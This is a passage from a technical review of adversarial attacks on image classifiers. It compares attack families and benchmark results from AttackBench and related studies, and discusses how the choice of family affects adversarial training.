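Where exact minima are out of reach, a pool of attacks can provide the standard. *AttackBench* takes the smallest distance that any attack in its pool found for each image and draws a robustness curve from these distances. An attack's score on one model, called its local optimality, is

(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A_pool).

Here ρ is the classifier's accuracy without an attack, and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the pool's curve reaches zero. A and A_pool are the areas under the attack's curve and the pool's curve from 0 to ε₀. Global optimality is the average of this score over several models. Scionis and colleagues (2026) use the same formula and call it the Attack Optimality Index.

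Suppose a test set has five images, and the classifier already gets one of them wrong. The table shows the distances that two attacks find for the other four.

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | fails | 2.0 |

Then ρ = 0.8 and ε₀ = 2.0, so ρε₀ = 1.6. With B's failure counted as 2.0, the areas are 0.76 for A, 0.84 for B and 0.70 for the pool. The scores are 0.84/0.90 ≈ 0.93 for A and 0.76/0.90 ≈ 0.84 for B. A score of 1 means an attack matches the pool at every budget in the range (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating the Evaluators*). Neither attack does so here, because each is better on a different image.

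The example also shows a weakness in how the score treats the hardest image. Because that image sets ε₀, B isn't penalized for failing on it. The image also sets the scale for all the others. If A's distance for it were 10 instead of 2, A's score would rise to 0.99 and B's to 0.98, even though nothing had changed on the other images.

### Errors that the whole pool misses

The score measures distance from the pool's results, not from d*. Suppose image 3 has an adversarial example at 0.5 that both attacks miss. A would score 0.84 against the true minima. The pool's combined results would score 0.90 against the true minima, but still score 1 against themselves. If someone later added an attack that found this example, A's score would fall from 0.93 to 0.84 without any change in A. Scores from different pools are therefore not directly comparable.

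A larger pool reduces this risk only if its attacks have different weaknesses. AttackBench's pool has 102 entries, but these implement only 20 attacks, all based on gradients.

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) created errors that strong attacks miss. They trained 26 small networks, with 10 to 75 input values, to misclassify chosen points near the edge of an L∞ ball while resisting attacks everywhere else in it. Of the 260 planted errors, 206 were missed by both AutoAttack and PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. On two networks that they examined more closely, the planted points were on average less than 0.001 from a correctly classified point, in balls of radius 0.2 and 0.5. A pool of these attacks would find no error in any of the 206 balls, so another attack that also found none would match the pool perfectly.

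These networks show that a whole pool can miss an error, but not how often that happens on normally trained networks. Zhou and colleagues built them to test verifiers, and the tests exposed bugs in three of them. Two had the same faulty calculation for average-pooling layers, and on one network both wrongly certified every ball that contained a planted error. A bug in a verifier can therefore make its proof of robustness wrong. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a new set of such networks, because most verification benchmarks lack known answers for their hardest cases.

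## What happens when the families are measured alike

Target-optimality attacks should, by design, find smaller distortions than attacks from the other two families. But in the first comparison on a common measure, in 2019, the Carlini–Wagner attack did much worse than PGD₂, a target-distortion attack. In larger and better controlled tests, attacks from these two families have since tied for the best results.

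### The 2019 comparison

Zhang and colleagues attacked one MNIST network and two ImageNet classifiers, Inception v3 and ResNetV2-50, using 1,000 ImageNet images from a 2017 competition. They ran target-distortion attacks at several budgets and kept the smallest successful distortion for each image. The table gives the mean L2 distortion, with the success probability in brackets.

| Attack | Family | MNIST | Inception v3 | ResNetV2-50 |
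|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | target distortion | 5.02 (0.89) | 5.92 (0.97) | 8.20 (0.92) |
| I-FGSM | target distortion | 2.69 (1.00) | 5.54 (1.00) | 7.58 (0.99) |
| PGD₂ | target distortion | 1.71 (1.00) | 1.80 (1.00) | 3.63 (1.00) |
| Carlini–Wagner | target optimality | 2.49 (1.00) | 4.91 (0.99) | 9.84 (0.99) |

PGD₂ had the lowest mean distance on all three networks. On ResNetV2-50, the Carlini–Wagner attack did worse than even single-step FGSM. On Inception v3, the Carlini–Wagner mean was at least 2.7 times the mean of the true minimum distances, because PGD₂'s distances are upper bounds on those minima and it succeeded on practically every image.

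Another result in the same paper shows that the attack was far from optimal. When the perturbation was required to be smooth wherever the image is smooth, the mean distortion on Inception v3 fell from 4.91 to 3.00, even though an extra constraint cannot lower the minimum possible distortion.

The test left out DeepFool, the researchers' own example of a target-success attack, so it provides no evidence about that family.

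### Why the Carlini–Wagner attack lost

The choice of norm explains the poor results of FGSM and I-FGSM. Both limit the L∞ distortion, but the table reports L2 distortion. Changing every value of an Inception v3 input by 1/255 gives an L2 distortion of 2.03, which is already above PGD₂'s mean. The difference in norm doesn't explain the Carlini–Wagner result, because that attack and PGD₂ both work in L2.

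PGD₂ benefited from the search over budgets, but it used the same short list of budgets for every image. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a separate penalty weight for each image, which should have given it the advantage.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that Adam, the attack's optimiser, may be partly responsible. Adam divides each variable's step by the recent size of its gradient, so where the loss has a large gradient, the distortion term's pull back towards the original image is weaker. However, Carlini and Wagner found that plain gradient descent and Adam reached equally good solutions, and the smooth version also used Adam.

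The attack's settings are a more likely cause. Later in 2019, Zhang and colleagues tested it again in *Walking on the Edge*, using the same classifier and the same set of ImageNet images. They lowered the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 and the initial penalty constant from 100 to 20. With only 100 gradients per image, the attack's mean distortion was 1.70, slightly below PGD₂'s 1.85, even though this benchmark rounded every image to 8-bit values. Before rounding, PGD₂ still kept 61% of images within a distortion of 1, compared with 23% for the other attack. But the 2.7-fold gap had disappeared, although both attacks still solved the same problems as before.

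Too few iterations probably limited the attack's performance in the second test. Carlini and Wagner had allowed up to 200,000 iterations per image, 2,000 times as many as in that test. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark puts the attack "under stress".

### Results at 20 and 100 gradients

The second benchmark added DDN and Boundary Projection (BP) but again left out DeepFool. The table shows the mean L2 distortion after rounding, with the success probability in brackets. The last column gives the share of ImageNet images on which the attack succeeded with a distortion of at most 1.

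| Attack | Gradients | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | ImageNet, P(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 5.65 (0.95) | 9.18 (0.88) | 0.00 |
| I-FGSM | 20 | 3.54 (1.00) | 4.90 (1.00) | 0.00 |
| I-FGSM | 100 | 3.53 (1.00) | 4.90 (1.00) | 0.00 |
| PGD₂ | 20 | 0.66 (1.00) | 3.63 (0.63) | 0.00 |
| PGD₂ | 100 | 0.60 (1.00) | 1.85 (1.00) | 0.00 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 5 × 20 | 0.56 (0.99) | 1.70 (1.00) | 0.00 |
| DDN | 20 | 0.63 (1.00) | 1.18 (0.99) | 0.05 |
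| DDN | 100 | 0.21 (1.00) | 0.43 (1.00) | 0.97 |
| BP | 20 | 0.49 (0.97) | 0.35 (1.00) | 0.96 |
| BP | 100 | 0.30 (0.97) | 0.28 (1.00) | 1.00 |

At 100 gradients on ImageNet, the means for the Carlini–Wagner attack and PGD₂ differ by less than a tenth, although the two attacks belong to different families. The means for the Carlini–Wagner attack and BP, which are both target-optimality attacks, differ by a factor of six.

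DDN and BP benefit from rounding during the attack, while the other attacks round only at the end. But DDN and BP also had the lowest mean distortion without any rounding. With 100 gradient computations on ImageNet, it was 0.16 for BP, 0.28 for DDN, 1.11 for PGD₂ and 1.37 for Carlini–Wagner.

I-FGSM did not improve with 80 extra gradients, probably because its step size of 0.08 was too large. A mean L2 distortion of 4.90 corresponds to a change of about 0.01 in each pixel value, so at budgets near that level a single step is several times wider than the whole ball. After each step, the projection would put nearly every value back on the edge of its permitted range. The image could only jump between corners of the ball, which all have nearly the same L2 distortion.

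The differences between attacks were much smaller on a network with adversarial training. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD examples, the mean distortions at 100 gradients were 1.02 for PGD₂, 0.87 for DDN and 0.88 for BP. PGD₂'s distortion was only 17% larger than DDN's on this network, compared with nearly three times as large on the ordinary one.

### AttackBench: 102 implementations under one query limit

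The 2019 tests are now mainly of historical interest because they covered few attacks and didn't fully count each attack's computation. *AttackBench*, first released in 2024 and revised in 2025, ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks with their default settings and at most 2,000 queries per image, including queries used to search over budgets. It tested them on five networks with the whole CIFAR-10 test set, and on one undefended and three adversarially trained networks with 5,000 ImageNet images.

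The table gives optimality scores, measured against the pool's best distances, as percentages for L2 on CIFAR-10.

| Attack (library) | Undefended | Certified training | Confidence-calibrated training | Obfuscated gradients | Adversarial training | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Target distortion* | | | | | | |
| APGD (original code) | 97.9 | 81.1 | 96.6 | 92.8 | 96.0 | 92.9 |
| I-FGSM, L2 version (Foolbox) | 97.4 | 71.5 | 95.0 | 82.2 | 95.3 | 88.3 |
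| FGSM, L2 version (CleverHans) | 44.3 | 45.6 | 25.6 | 37.8 | 36.0 | 37.9 |
| *Target success* | | | | | | |
| DeepFool (Foolbox) | 67.2 | 57.6 | 27.1 | 0.9 | 50.0 | 40.6 |
| *Target optimality* | | | | | | |
| DDN (Foolbox) | 98.0 | 88.7 | 97.9 | 83.2 | 96.6 | 92.9 |
| Carlini–Wagner (AdvLib) | 96.0 | 58.2 | 81.3 | 79.0 | 94.4 | 81.8 |
| ALMA (AdvLib) | 98.9 | 82.8 | 62.5 | 37.6 | 98.4 | 76.0 |
| FAB (AdvLib) | 96.9 | 86.1 | 97.4 | 1.2 | 95.6 | 75.4 |

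APGD and DDN, which belong to different families, tie for first place. On the undefended network, every attack in the table except FGSM and DeepFool scores between 96.0 and 98.9. Scores on the adversarially trained network are almost as close together.

The attacks' scores differ on the less common defences, but the differences don't follow the families. ALMA has the highest score in the table on two networks and one of the lowest on the network with obfuscated gradients. That network keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the others to zero, so its output can jump as the image changes.

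FAB and DeepFool score about 1 on the same network, even though both caused an error on at least 98% of the images. They belong to different families, but both use the linear estimate of the distance to the boundary to choose their steps. If the gradient is misleading, this estimate can be far too large, and the attack then steps well past the nearest error. APGD and DDN, which use the gradient only for direction, score 92.8 and 83.2.

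DeepFool's low average also reflects how few of its allowed queries it used. On the undefended network, it stopped after about 160 queries and 21 seconds, while DDN used 2,000 queries and took 262 seconds. *AttackBench* shows that DeepFool is a poor choice when 2,000 queries are available, but doesn't test how well DDN performs with only 160.

The limit restricted the Carlini–Wagner attack in a different way. Most implementations run 10,000 steps for each penalty weight by default, so the benchmark had to shorten both the runs and the search. Its scores therefore apply to a much reduced version of the attack.

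### The same attack in different code

Switching to another implementation of the same attack can change the result more than switching to another family. The Foolbox version of I-FGSM in the table averages 88.3, while the version in the ART library averages 22.6 on the same five networks under the same limit.

APGD varies even more. On ImageNet, the AdvLib version scored 95.9 in L2 and 97.0 in L∞, while the original code scored 36.2 and 39.1. *AttackBench* reports that the original code used the cross-entropy loss and AdvLib used the DLR loss. This difference may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it, because the two versions scored close together on CIFAR-10, averaging 92.9 and 90.8 in L2.

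For L1 on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9 in the original code but 25.6 in ART, and the cause is clearer here. ART starts the attack from five random points by default, while the original code uses one. The extra starts used up the queries before the search could reach smaller perturbation budgets. Restarts normally make an attack stronger, but under a fixed query limit they can increase its measured distortion.

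Some implementations had errors. The TorchAttacks version of DeepFool can crash when an image belongs to the last class, and the original code of the Brendel–Bethge attack crashes unless every image is misclassified after initialisation. Cinà and colleagues advise checking an attack's implementation before relying on it to test a model.

The benchmark's own figures also need checking. The TorchAttacks version of APGD made one forward pass and no backward passes on the undefended network. It succeeded on 5.2% of the images, presumably the ones the network already got wrong. By the benchmark's formula it should score zero, but the published score is 66.2. Scores for implementations that fail on many images are therefore unreliable. This problem shouldn't affect the leading attacks, which succeeded on nearly every image.

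### Attack ensembles against AutoAttack in 2026

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues compared combinations of minimum-norm attacks with the four attacks of AutoAttack. They used 30 defended networks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each.

They built the ensembles on 17 of the networks and kept 13 for testing. Their procedure started with no attacks and repeatedly gave more queries to whichever attack would raise the ensemble's average score most per added query. It could also use queries for random restarts and for runs aimed at particular wrong classes. They saved the ensembles when the total reached 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image.

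The table gives the results on the 13 test networks at 12,000 queries. The standard budgets in L2 are 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3.0 for ImageNet. In L∞ they are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Norm | Whole-curve score, ensemble | Whole-curve score, AutoAttack | Networks where the ensemble was at least as strong at the standard budget | Mean accuracy at the standard budget, ensemble minus AutoAttack |
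|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 98.9 | 97.8 | 10 of 13 | −0.6 points |
| L2 | 99.6 | 97.1 | 13 of 13 | −1.5 points |
| L∞ | 99.6 | 99.2 | 5 of 13 | +0.2 points |

A negative difference means the ensemble reduced accuracy more and was therefore the stronger attack. In L2, it was at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13 networks, even with 4,000 queries. Most of the improvement came from ImageNet, where the average difference at 12,000 queries was 2.9 points, compared with 0.7 on CIFAR-10. In the clearest case, the ensemble reduced an ImageNet network's accuracy to 15.5%, compared with 20.3% for AutoAttack.

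In L∞, AutoAttack was slightly stronger on average, and its largest lead was 0.9 points. Scionis and colleagues suggest that L∞ attacks have little room left to improve, because most research on evaluation and adversarial training has used that norm.

The whole-curve scores favour the ensembles, partly because they compare each method with the best results from the same pool of attacks used to build the ensembles. AutoAttack's curve also comes from only ten budgets joined by straight lines, which can overstate the accuracy it leaves between them. The comparison at the standard budget has neither problem, but it favours AutoAttack because the researchers chose the ensembles for their performance over the whole curve.

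The two methods also use different amounts of computation. AutoAttack stops working on an image once one of its attacks succeeds, so in L∞ it used between 192 and 6,691 queries on average, depending on the network. The largest ensemble has 12,000 queries, but they provide the whole curve instead of one point.

This comparison did not cleanly separate the families. AutoAttack contains FAB, a target-optimality attack, and Square, a black-box attack, as well as two versions of APGD. The ensembles depend heavily on APGD_min, a modified APGD, which received 7,500 of the 12,000 queries in L∞ and 2,900 in L2. DDN, joint first in *AttackBench*, received none in L2. Even a strong attack adds little to an ensemble if the other members already find most of the same errors.

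### What predicts an attack's performance

Attacks in the same family can score very differently depending on other design choices. FGSM, I-FGSM and APGD are all target-distortion attacks, but their best implementations in *AttackBench* score 62.9, 94.6 and 97.5 in L∞ on CIFAR-10. Repeating the gradient step adds about 32 points, and APGD's automatic step sizes and other changes add about three more.

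Nearly all of the top attacks in the benchmark rescale or project the gradient, so that its size doesn't determine the length of the step. Many also change the step size during the run, and none of the attacks ranked first keeps it fixed. Only a few of the top attacks use momentum or optimisers such as Adam. These patterns hold for both target-distortion and target-optimality attacks, but they are observations about successful attacks, not results of controlled experiments.

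Attacks that solve the same problem can differ in strength because they update the image differently. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) compared PGD with three versions of the Frank–Wolfe method on three types of model and two datasets. Frank–Wolfe moves part of the way towards the point in the ball that minimises the linear approximation of the loss, so unlike PGD it needs no projection. The plain version reduced accuracy more than PGD and the two more elaborate versions did in every test. The paper suggests that the elaborate versions may have changed too few pixel values.

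Recent work on target-distortion attacks has also focused on these choices. *SDM* (2026) keeps the gradient-based approach but changes the objective and loss in successive stages of the run. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (August 2026) describes robustness evaluations as particularly sensitive to the attack's configuration and implementation.

An attack's family is a better guide to how much work it takes to measure than to how well it scores, because target-distortion attacks need a search over perturbation budgets. In *AttackBench*'s L1 tests on ImageNet, for example, APGD scored 98.0 and PDPGD, a target-optimality attack, scored 97.3. APGD took three times as long, though part of the difference came from its original code.

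These benchmarks provide too little evidence to judge the target-success family. They include only one attack that Zhang and colleagues assigned to it, DeepFool, whose results reflect both stopping at the first error and using a linear distance estimate. Running DeepFool and DDN with the same small number of queries would help separate these two effects.

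## Whether there are three families or two

Zhang and colleagues name only DeepFool as an example of a target-success attack, so the case for three families depends largely on whether DeepFool needs a family of its own. It doesn't have one in most other classifications. By the end of 2019, the same four researchers were using two groups.

### The argument for three

Attacks differ in what they hold fixed. A target-distortion attack needs a perturbation budget in advance, while DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack need no budget but require a misclassification. *AttackBench* makes this difference look smaller by describing every attack as facing one problem with two objectives, a low loss and a small perturbation. Fixing a budget and minimizing the norm are then two ways of choosing a point on the same trade-off curve.

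The choice of point still changes the correct answer. For the parabola f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − x₁ − x₂² with the original at (0, 0.1), the exact target-distortion and target-optimality solutions differ. So the distinction is real, but it separates the attacks into only two groups, because DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack both require an error and let the distortion vary.

Counting a third family also requires claiming that stopping at success is a different aim from minimising distortion. *AttackBench* partly supports this by noting that a minimum-norm attack has to both find a valid adversarial example and make its perturbation small. A target-success attack does only the first, which may be all some attackers want. Chan (2020) also notes in *Lecture 34 Min-Distance Attacks* that an attack can fool a classifier without being optimal.

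But target success alone is too easy, because replacing a photograph of a cat with a photograph of a dog solves the problem perfectly. An attacker who would accept any misclassification as long as the distortion is tolerable has a distortion budget in mind, even if the optimization problem doesn't include it.

A defender of the third family can reply that DeepFool should be classified by its procedure, which doesn't minimise the total distortion. Chan defines DeepFool as minimising the distance from the original image x₀ to the boundary, but the step he derives minimises the distance from the current image xₖ. The two distances are the same only on the first step.

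Keeping x₀ in the formula gives a different attack, which projects the original image onto each new linear estimate of the boundary. On the parabola, each of its first four steps produces a misclassified image, at distortions of 0.971, 0.887, 0.803 and 0.785. The last is 0.2% above the minimum, while DeepFool without its overshoot stops at 0.971. Both attacks take the same first step, so the new one would also return 0.971 if it stopped at the first error, and the whole improvement here depends on continuing past that point. The stopping rule is part of the search, and changing it doesn't change which misclassified image is nearest to the original.

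Some attacks that seek the least distortion contain a target-success attack. The first stage of Boundary Projection (BP) is one, and in *Walking on the Edge* it takes an average of seven iterations on MNIST and CIFAR-10. SuperDeepFool contains DeepFool, which on its own looks like the first part of a search for the least distortion.

The last part of the argument is that each aim needs its own performance measure, but the original classification has only two measures for its three families. *Walking on the Edge* acknowledges that it is hard to define a fair comparison between attacks that fix the distortion and attacks that fix success, which is a good reason to keep those two groups apart. Comparing DeepFool with the Carlini–Wagner attack doesn't raise this difficulty, because both return distances.

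### How the classification changed in 2019

*Smooth Adversarial Examples*, which introduced the three families in March 2019, itself partly groups them into two. Zhang and colleagues aim to make a perturbation as smooth as the image it alters. They treat target-distortion and target-success attacks together as "simple attacks", with one update rule for both, and smooth the gradient before each step. For target-optimality attacks, they add smoothness to the optimisation problem as a constraint.

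*Walking on the Edge*, from December 2019, divides the attacker's problem into two forms:

- Target distortion: minimise the probability of the true class, with a distortion of at most ε.
- Target success: minimise the distortion, subject to an error.

The term "target success" thus came to refer to the problem previously called target optimality. The researchers reclassified the L-BFGS and Carlini–Wagner attacks as target-success attacks and added DDN. They had said that target-optimality attacks typically require more computation, and now said this of target-success attacks.

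DeepFool was previously the typical example of a target-success attack, but it does not fit the new definition, which requires such an attack to minimise distortion. The paper describes no DeepFool step under either form and mentions DeepFool only afterwards, as an attack that targets success without optimising for distortion.

The two papers merge different pairs of families because they sort attacks by different criteria. Sorting by algorithm puts DeepFool with FGSM, since both take gradient steps without a distortion term. Target success belongs with target optimality if attacks are sorted by whether they must cause an error. *Walking on the Edge* doesn't explain the change, but a two-way division suits its presentation of BP as the counterpart of PGD₂. The journal version of the earlier paper kept all three families in November 2020, so the change wasn't a retraction.

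### Rival classifications

The most common alternative sorts attacks by aim. *AttackBench* divides them into fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks, and lists DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner, DDN and FAB as minimum-norm. Abdollahpour and colleagues make the same division but call the first group "bounded-norm". They describe DeepFool as the first method to seek minimum-norm perturbations, although the L-BFGS attack had done so in 2013. Since one of them helped design DeepFool, their classification is good evidence of what its designers wanted, but weaker evidence of what the procedure does.

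In *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) sort attacks into two groups, mainly by algorithm. Gradient-projection attacks step along a gradient and project the result, while Lagrange-form attacks minimise a weighted sum of distortion and loss. The team built a version of their own attack for each group, meant to produce adversarial images that still work after Facebook, WeChat or QQ has compressed and filtered them.

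This scheme groups DDN with FGSM and PGD because it also takes a gradient step and adjusts the perturbation's length. But Liu and colleagues define gradient projection as a search within a distortion budget, and DDN has no preset budget. DeepFool and BP fit neither group, so they are classed as "other attacks". A classification by algorithm will probably need a catch-all group like this whenever someone invents a new kind of step.

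Chan's *Lecture 33 Adversarial Attack* (2020) sorts attacks into three groups by mathematical formulation. A minimum-distance attack finds the smallest perturbation that causes an error, a maximum-loss attack pushes the score as far as possible within a perturbation budget, and a regularisation-based attack minimises a weighted sum of the two objectives. The lectures that follow treat FGSM and PGD as maximum-loss attacks, DeepFool as a minimum-distance attack and Carlini–Wagner as a regularisation-based attack.

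Chan's classification puts the best-known attacks into the same three groups as the March 2019 classification, but for nearly opposite reasons. Zhang and colleagues separate DeepFool from Carlini–Wagner because DeepFool doesn't minimise distortion. Chan separates them because DeepFool starts from the exact minimum-distance problem, while Carlini–Wagner solves what *Lecture 35 Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks* (2020) calls a soft version of it. The soft version replaces the exact problem's infinite penalty on a correctly classified image with a finite one.

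Chan also states that all three formulations give the same optimal value if one adjusts their parameters. This is true for a linear classifier with two classes and a squared L2 penalty. For example, if w = (3, 4), f(x) = 1 and λ multiplies the squared distortion, then λ = 12.5 gives the nearest boundary point, and changing λ can give any other nonzero distortion.

The equivalence fails with the plain L2 norm, which Chan's general definition allows. For the same linear classifier, minimizing the sum then leaves the image unchanged if λ is above 5, and the sum has no minimum if λ is below 5. Chan notes a similar problem for L1 and shows that the hinge in the Carlini–Wagner loss guarantees a minimum.

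When the boundary is curved, a weighted sum can fail to single out the maximum-loss solutions for some budgets, even with the squared norm and the hinge. On the parabola with the original at (0, 0), the distortion of the best image jumps from 0.5 to 0.866 as λ falls below 1. The maximum-loss problem with a budget of 0.7 has solutions at (0.5, ±0.490), but no λ singles them out. Every positive λ below 1 still gives the true minimum distortion of 0.866. This suggests treating regularisation as a way to solve the minimum-distance problem instead of as a third problem.

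In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022), Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues sort the parts of attacks instead of whole attacks. An attack's "surface" turns the model's derivatives into a direction, using a loss, a norm and a saliency map, which is a rule for weighting the input features. Its "traveler" moves the image, using an optimiser and, optionally, a random start, a change of variables or both. They considered four losses, three saliency maps, three norms and four optimisers, with the random start and the change of variables each on or off. That gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 576 combinations, of which only eight were known attacks. They treat DeepFool's step as a saliency map, which one can combine with Adam or a random start.

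Sheatsley and colleagues don't include the attack's aim among these components. Their general problem is to find the smallest perturbation within a budget that causes an error, which combines both of the usual aims. But the choice of loss can still change what the attack tries to minimise, because their Carlini–Wagner loss includes the distortion and cross-entropy doesn't.

| Classification | Sorts by | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner | DDN |
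|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Smooth Adversarial Examples* | what the procedure pursues | target success | target optimality | not listed |
| *Walking on the Edge* | problem | targets success without minimising distortion | target success | target success |
| *AttackBench* | aim | minimum-norm | minimum-norm | minimum-norm |
| Liu and colleagues | algorithm | other | Lagrange form | gradient projection |
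| Chan | formulation | minimum distance | regularisation | not listed |
| Sheatsley and colleagues | components | a saliency map | a loss, a change of variables and Adam | a possible addition to the norm component |

In *On Attacks (Dis)Similarities to Test Adversarial Defense*, Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli tested whether attacks form natural groups. They ran 12 white-box and black-box attacks in 222 configurations on 100 CIFAR-10 images against each of two networks. They described each altered image with 12 measures of distance and image quality, then looked for clusters. A few attacks with very similar formulas clustered together, but others with similar formulas didn't, and many attacks belonged to no group.

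Puccetti and colleagues conclude that grouping attacks by their mathematical formulation is not effective. Their result is a good reason not to expect attacks in the same family to produce similar perturbations. It is weaker evidence against classifying attacks by aim, since two imperfect attacks can both search for the nearest misclassified image and return different images.

### Problem or solver: five hard cases

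Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the problem an attack is meant to solve with the method it uses to search for a solution. A difference between attacks belongs to the problem if it would change what a perfect solver returns, and to the method if it changes only what an imperfect search finds or how long the search takes.

On the parabola, PGD₂ with steps of 0.1 and a budget of 1.5 stopped at its first success, at a distortion of 0.890. The run would have been the same with a budget of 1 or with no budget, because the image never reached the edge of the ball. On this image, the attack behaves exactly like a target-success attack. The budget is still part of the problem, since a small enough budget would make success impossible.

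In a two-way scheme, target success is mathematically an extreme case of target distortion. With the hinge loss, minimising the loss within ε is the same task as finding any error within ε, provided the ball contains one. Removing the limit on ε gives target success. DeepFool's short steps, however, are clearly meant to find the least distortion.

Someone who runs PGD at many budgets and keeps the smallest successful distortion is looking for d*, which is a minimum-norm problem, even though each run solves a fixed-budget one. *AttackBench* uses this kind of search to rank APGD beside minimum-norm attacks. The same program can therefore be used for either problem, depending on how the tester runs it.

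In the Carlini–Wagner attack, the parameter κ sets how far the wrong class must lead. Changing κ changes which image is best, so κ is part of the problem definition. On the parabola with the original at (0, 0.1), setting κ = 0.5 moves the best image from the boundary to about (0.451, 1.024) and raises the least distortion from 0.784 to 1.028. A test that looks only for the smallest distortion causing an error would count this as 31% too much, although the image is optimal for κ = 0.5.

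A perfect target-distortion attack with a budget of 1.028 would return the same image, because no image within that distance has a lower score. The two families are nearly equivalent in this case, but they differ over many images, because a fixed κ lets the distortion vary from image to image and a fixed budget lets the confidence vary.

A perfect version of DDN would return the misclassified input nearest the original, so its problem is minimum-norm. Its solver resembles PGD₂ with a changing radius. If γ, which sets how fast the radius changes, were zero, DDN would search a sphere of fixed radius 1. Liu and colleagues therefore have a sensible basis for classifying DDN by its solver, while *AttackBench* classifies it by its problem.

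AutoAttack includes FAB, a minimum-norm attack, but tests only whether an error exists within ε. If ε is 0.5 and FAB finds an error at distance 0.45, reducing that distance to 0.38 improves FAB's solution to the minimum-norm problem but doesn't change the test result. The extra search can waste computation, but the error is still valid. Abdollahpour and colleagues added SuperDeepFool, another minimum-norm attack, to AutoAttack and report that this made the ensemble much faster.

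By the same test, the norm and the choice between a targeted and an untargeted attack are part of the problem, while penalty weights, step sizes, random starts and the choice between projection and a penalty are part of the solver. The loss is part of the solver in a minimum-norm problem, where it only guides the search, because an image qualifies by being misclassified, whatever its loss. It is part of the problem when the budget is fixed, because the attack then minimises the loss itself, and replacing the margin with the probability of the true class, for example, can change which image is best.

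DeepFool was designed to find the least distortion. If the problem is defined that way, its stopping rule is part of the solver, which favours two families over three. But the usual two-way labels group DeepFool with DDN, even though only DDN keeps trying to shorten the perturbation after its first success. The third family made this difference clear, so a description of a minimum-norm attack should include what it does after it first succeeds.

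## What the choice of family changes for defences

Researchers who defend classifiers use attacks to train models and to rank them. For both tasks, they can fix a distortion budget or search for the smallest change that causes an error. This choice affects which images a defence protects and which defences appear strongest.

### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training looks for network parameters θ that keep the loss low even when an attacker alters the training images. It is simplest to describe with the ordinary training loss L, which is large when the network is wrong, so here the attacker raises the loss. In the version that Mądry and colleagues made standard, the problem is to

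minimise over θ the average over training images of max L(x + r; θ), where the maximum is over all r with ‖r‖ ≤ ε.

The inner maximum is a target-distortion problem. Training alternates between the attack and the network:

1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Attack each one within the budget ε, using the current network.
3. Compute the gradient of L with respect to the parameters at the altered images, and update the parameters.
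4. Continue with the next batch.

In the third step, the trainer treats the altered images as fixed data. This shortcut works because the ball of allowed images stays the same when the parameters change. In a target-optimality problem, the allowed images are the misclassified ones, and every parameter update changes which images are misclassified. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) identifies this dependence as the main technical obstacle to training with minimal distortions.

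Target-distortion attacks also need less computation, which matters because adversarial training attacks every image again in each pass through the data. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) reports that the time per pass grows linearly with the number of PGD steps. A typical recipe in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) uses 10 steps and 110 passes. On the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that takes about 60 million gradients, including those for the parameter updates. The Carlini–Wagner attack used 90,000 gradients per image in the *SuperDeepFool* tests of Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, so a single pass over the same 50,000 images would take 4.5 billion.

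FGSM needs only one gradient per image. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that FGSM replaces the inner maximum with L(x) + ε‖g‖₁, where g is the input gradient. Training can make this sum small by flattening the loss at the original image, even if the loss rises steeply further out. Fast training methods can therefore produce a network that resists the training attack but not a stronger one. In *SORA* (2026), a network trained with the fast method MultiGrad had 36.7% accuracy under 10-step PGD when the training budget was 12/255, and 0% when it was 16/255.

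### Images closer to the boundary than ε

A fixed budget is the same for every training image, although the images differ in their distance to the boundary. Ding and colleagues worked out how this affects a single image. Their paper calls the distance to the boundary the "margin", which is written d* here. M(ε) is again the smallest score margin within distance ε.

Suppose a training step raises M(ε). If ε equals d*, then M(ε) was zero and is now positive, so the nearest error has moved further away. If ε is smaller than d*, the step guarantees only that the nearest error stays outside the ball. If ε is larger than d*, the ball already contains errors, and the step may make the worst of them less severe while another moves closer to the image.

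An example with one input value shows how this can happen. Let the margin at distance r from the image be 1 − 2r, so that d* = 0.5, and let ε = 1. The smallest margin in the ball is then −1. An update that changes the margin to 0.4 − r raises the smallest margin to −0.6, which counts as progress, but lowers d* to 0.4. With ε = 0.5, the same update would lower the smallest margin from 0 to −0.1, so training would move away from it.

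Ding and colleagues used a 1,000-step DDN attack to estimate how far 500 CIFAR-10 training images were from the decision boundary. After PGD training with an L2 budget of 2.5, 37.8% of the images were still within 0.05 of the boundary, while others had moved further away than the budget required. After training that adjusted the budget to each image, 20.4% were that close. But a budget of 2.5 is five times the usual L2 budget for CIFAR-10, so the problem is probably milder in ordinary use.

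Too large a budget can also make training fail. With an L∞ budget of 24/255, PGD training produced a network with about 10% accuracy, no better than guessing among ten classes. When the researchers instead raised the budget gradually from zero over the first 50 passes through the training data, the network reached 58.4% accuracy without an attack and 41.1% under attack at 8/255. Their analysis predicts this improvement, because a small initial budget is less likely to exceed an image's distance to the boundary.

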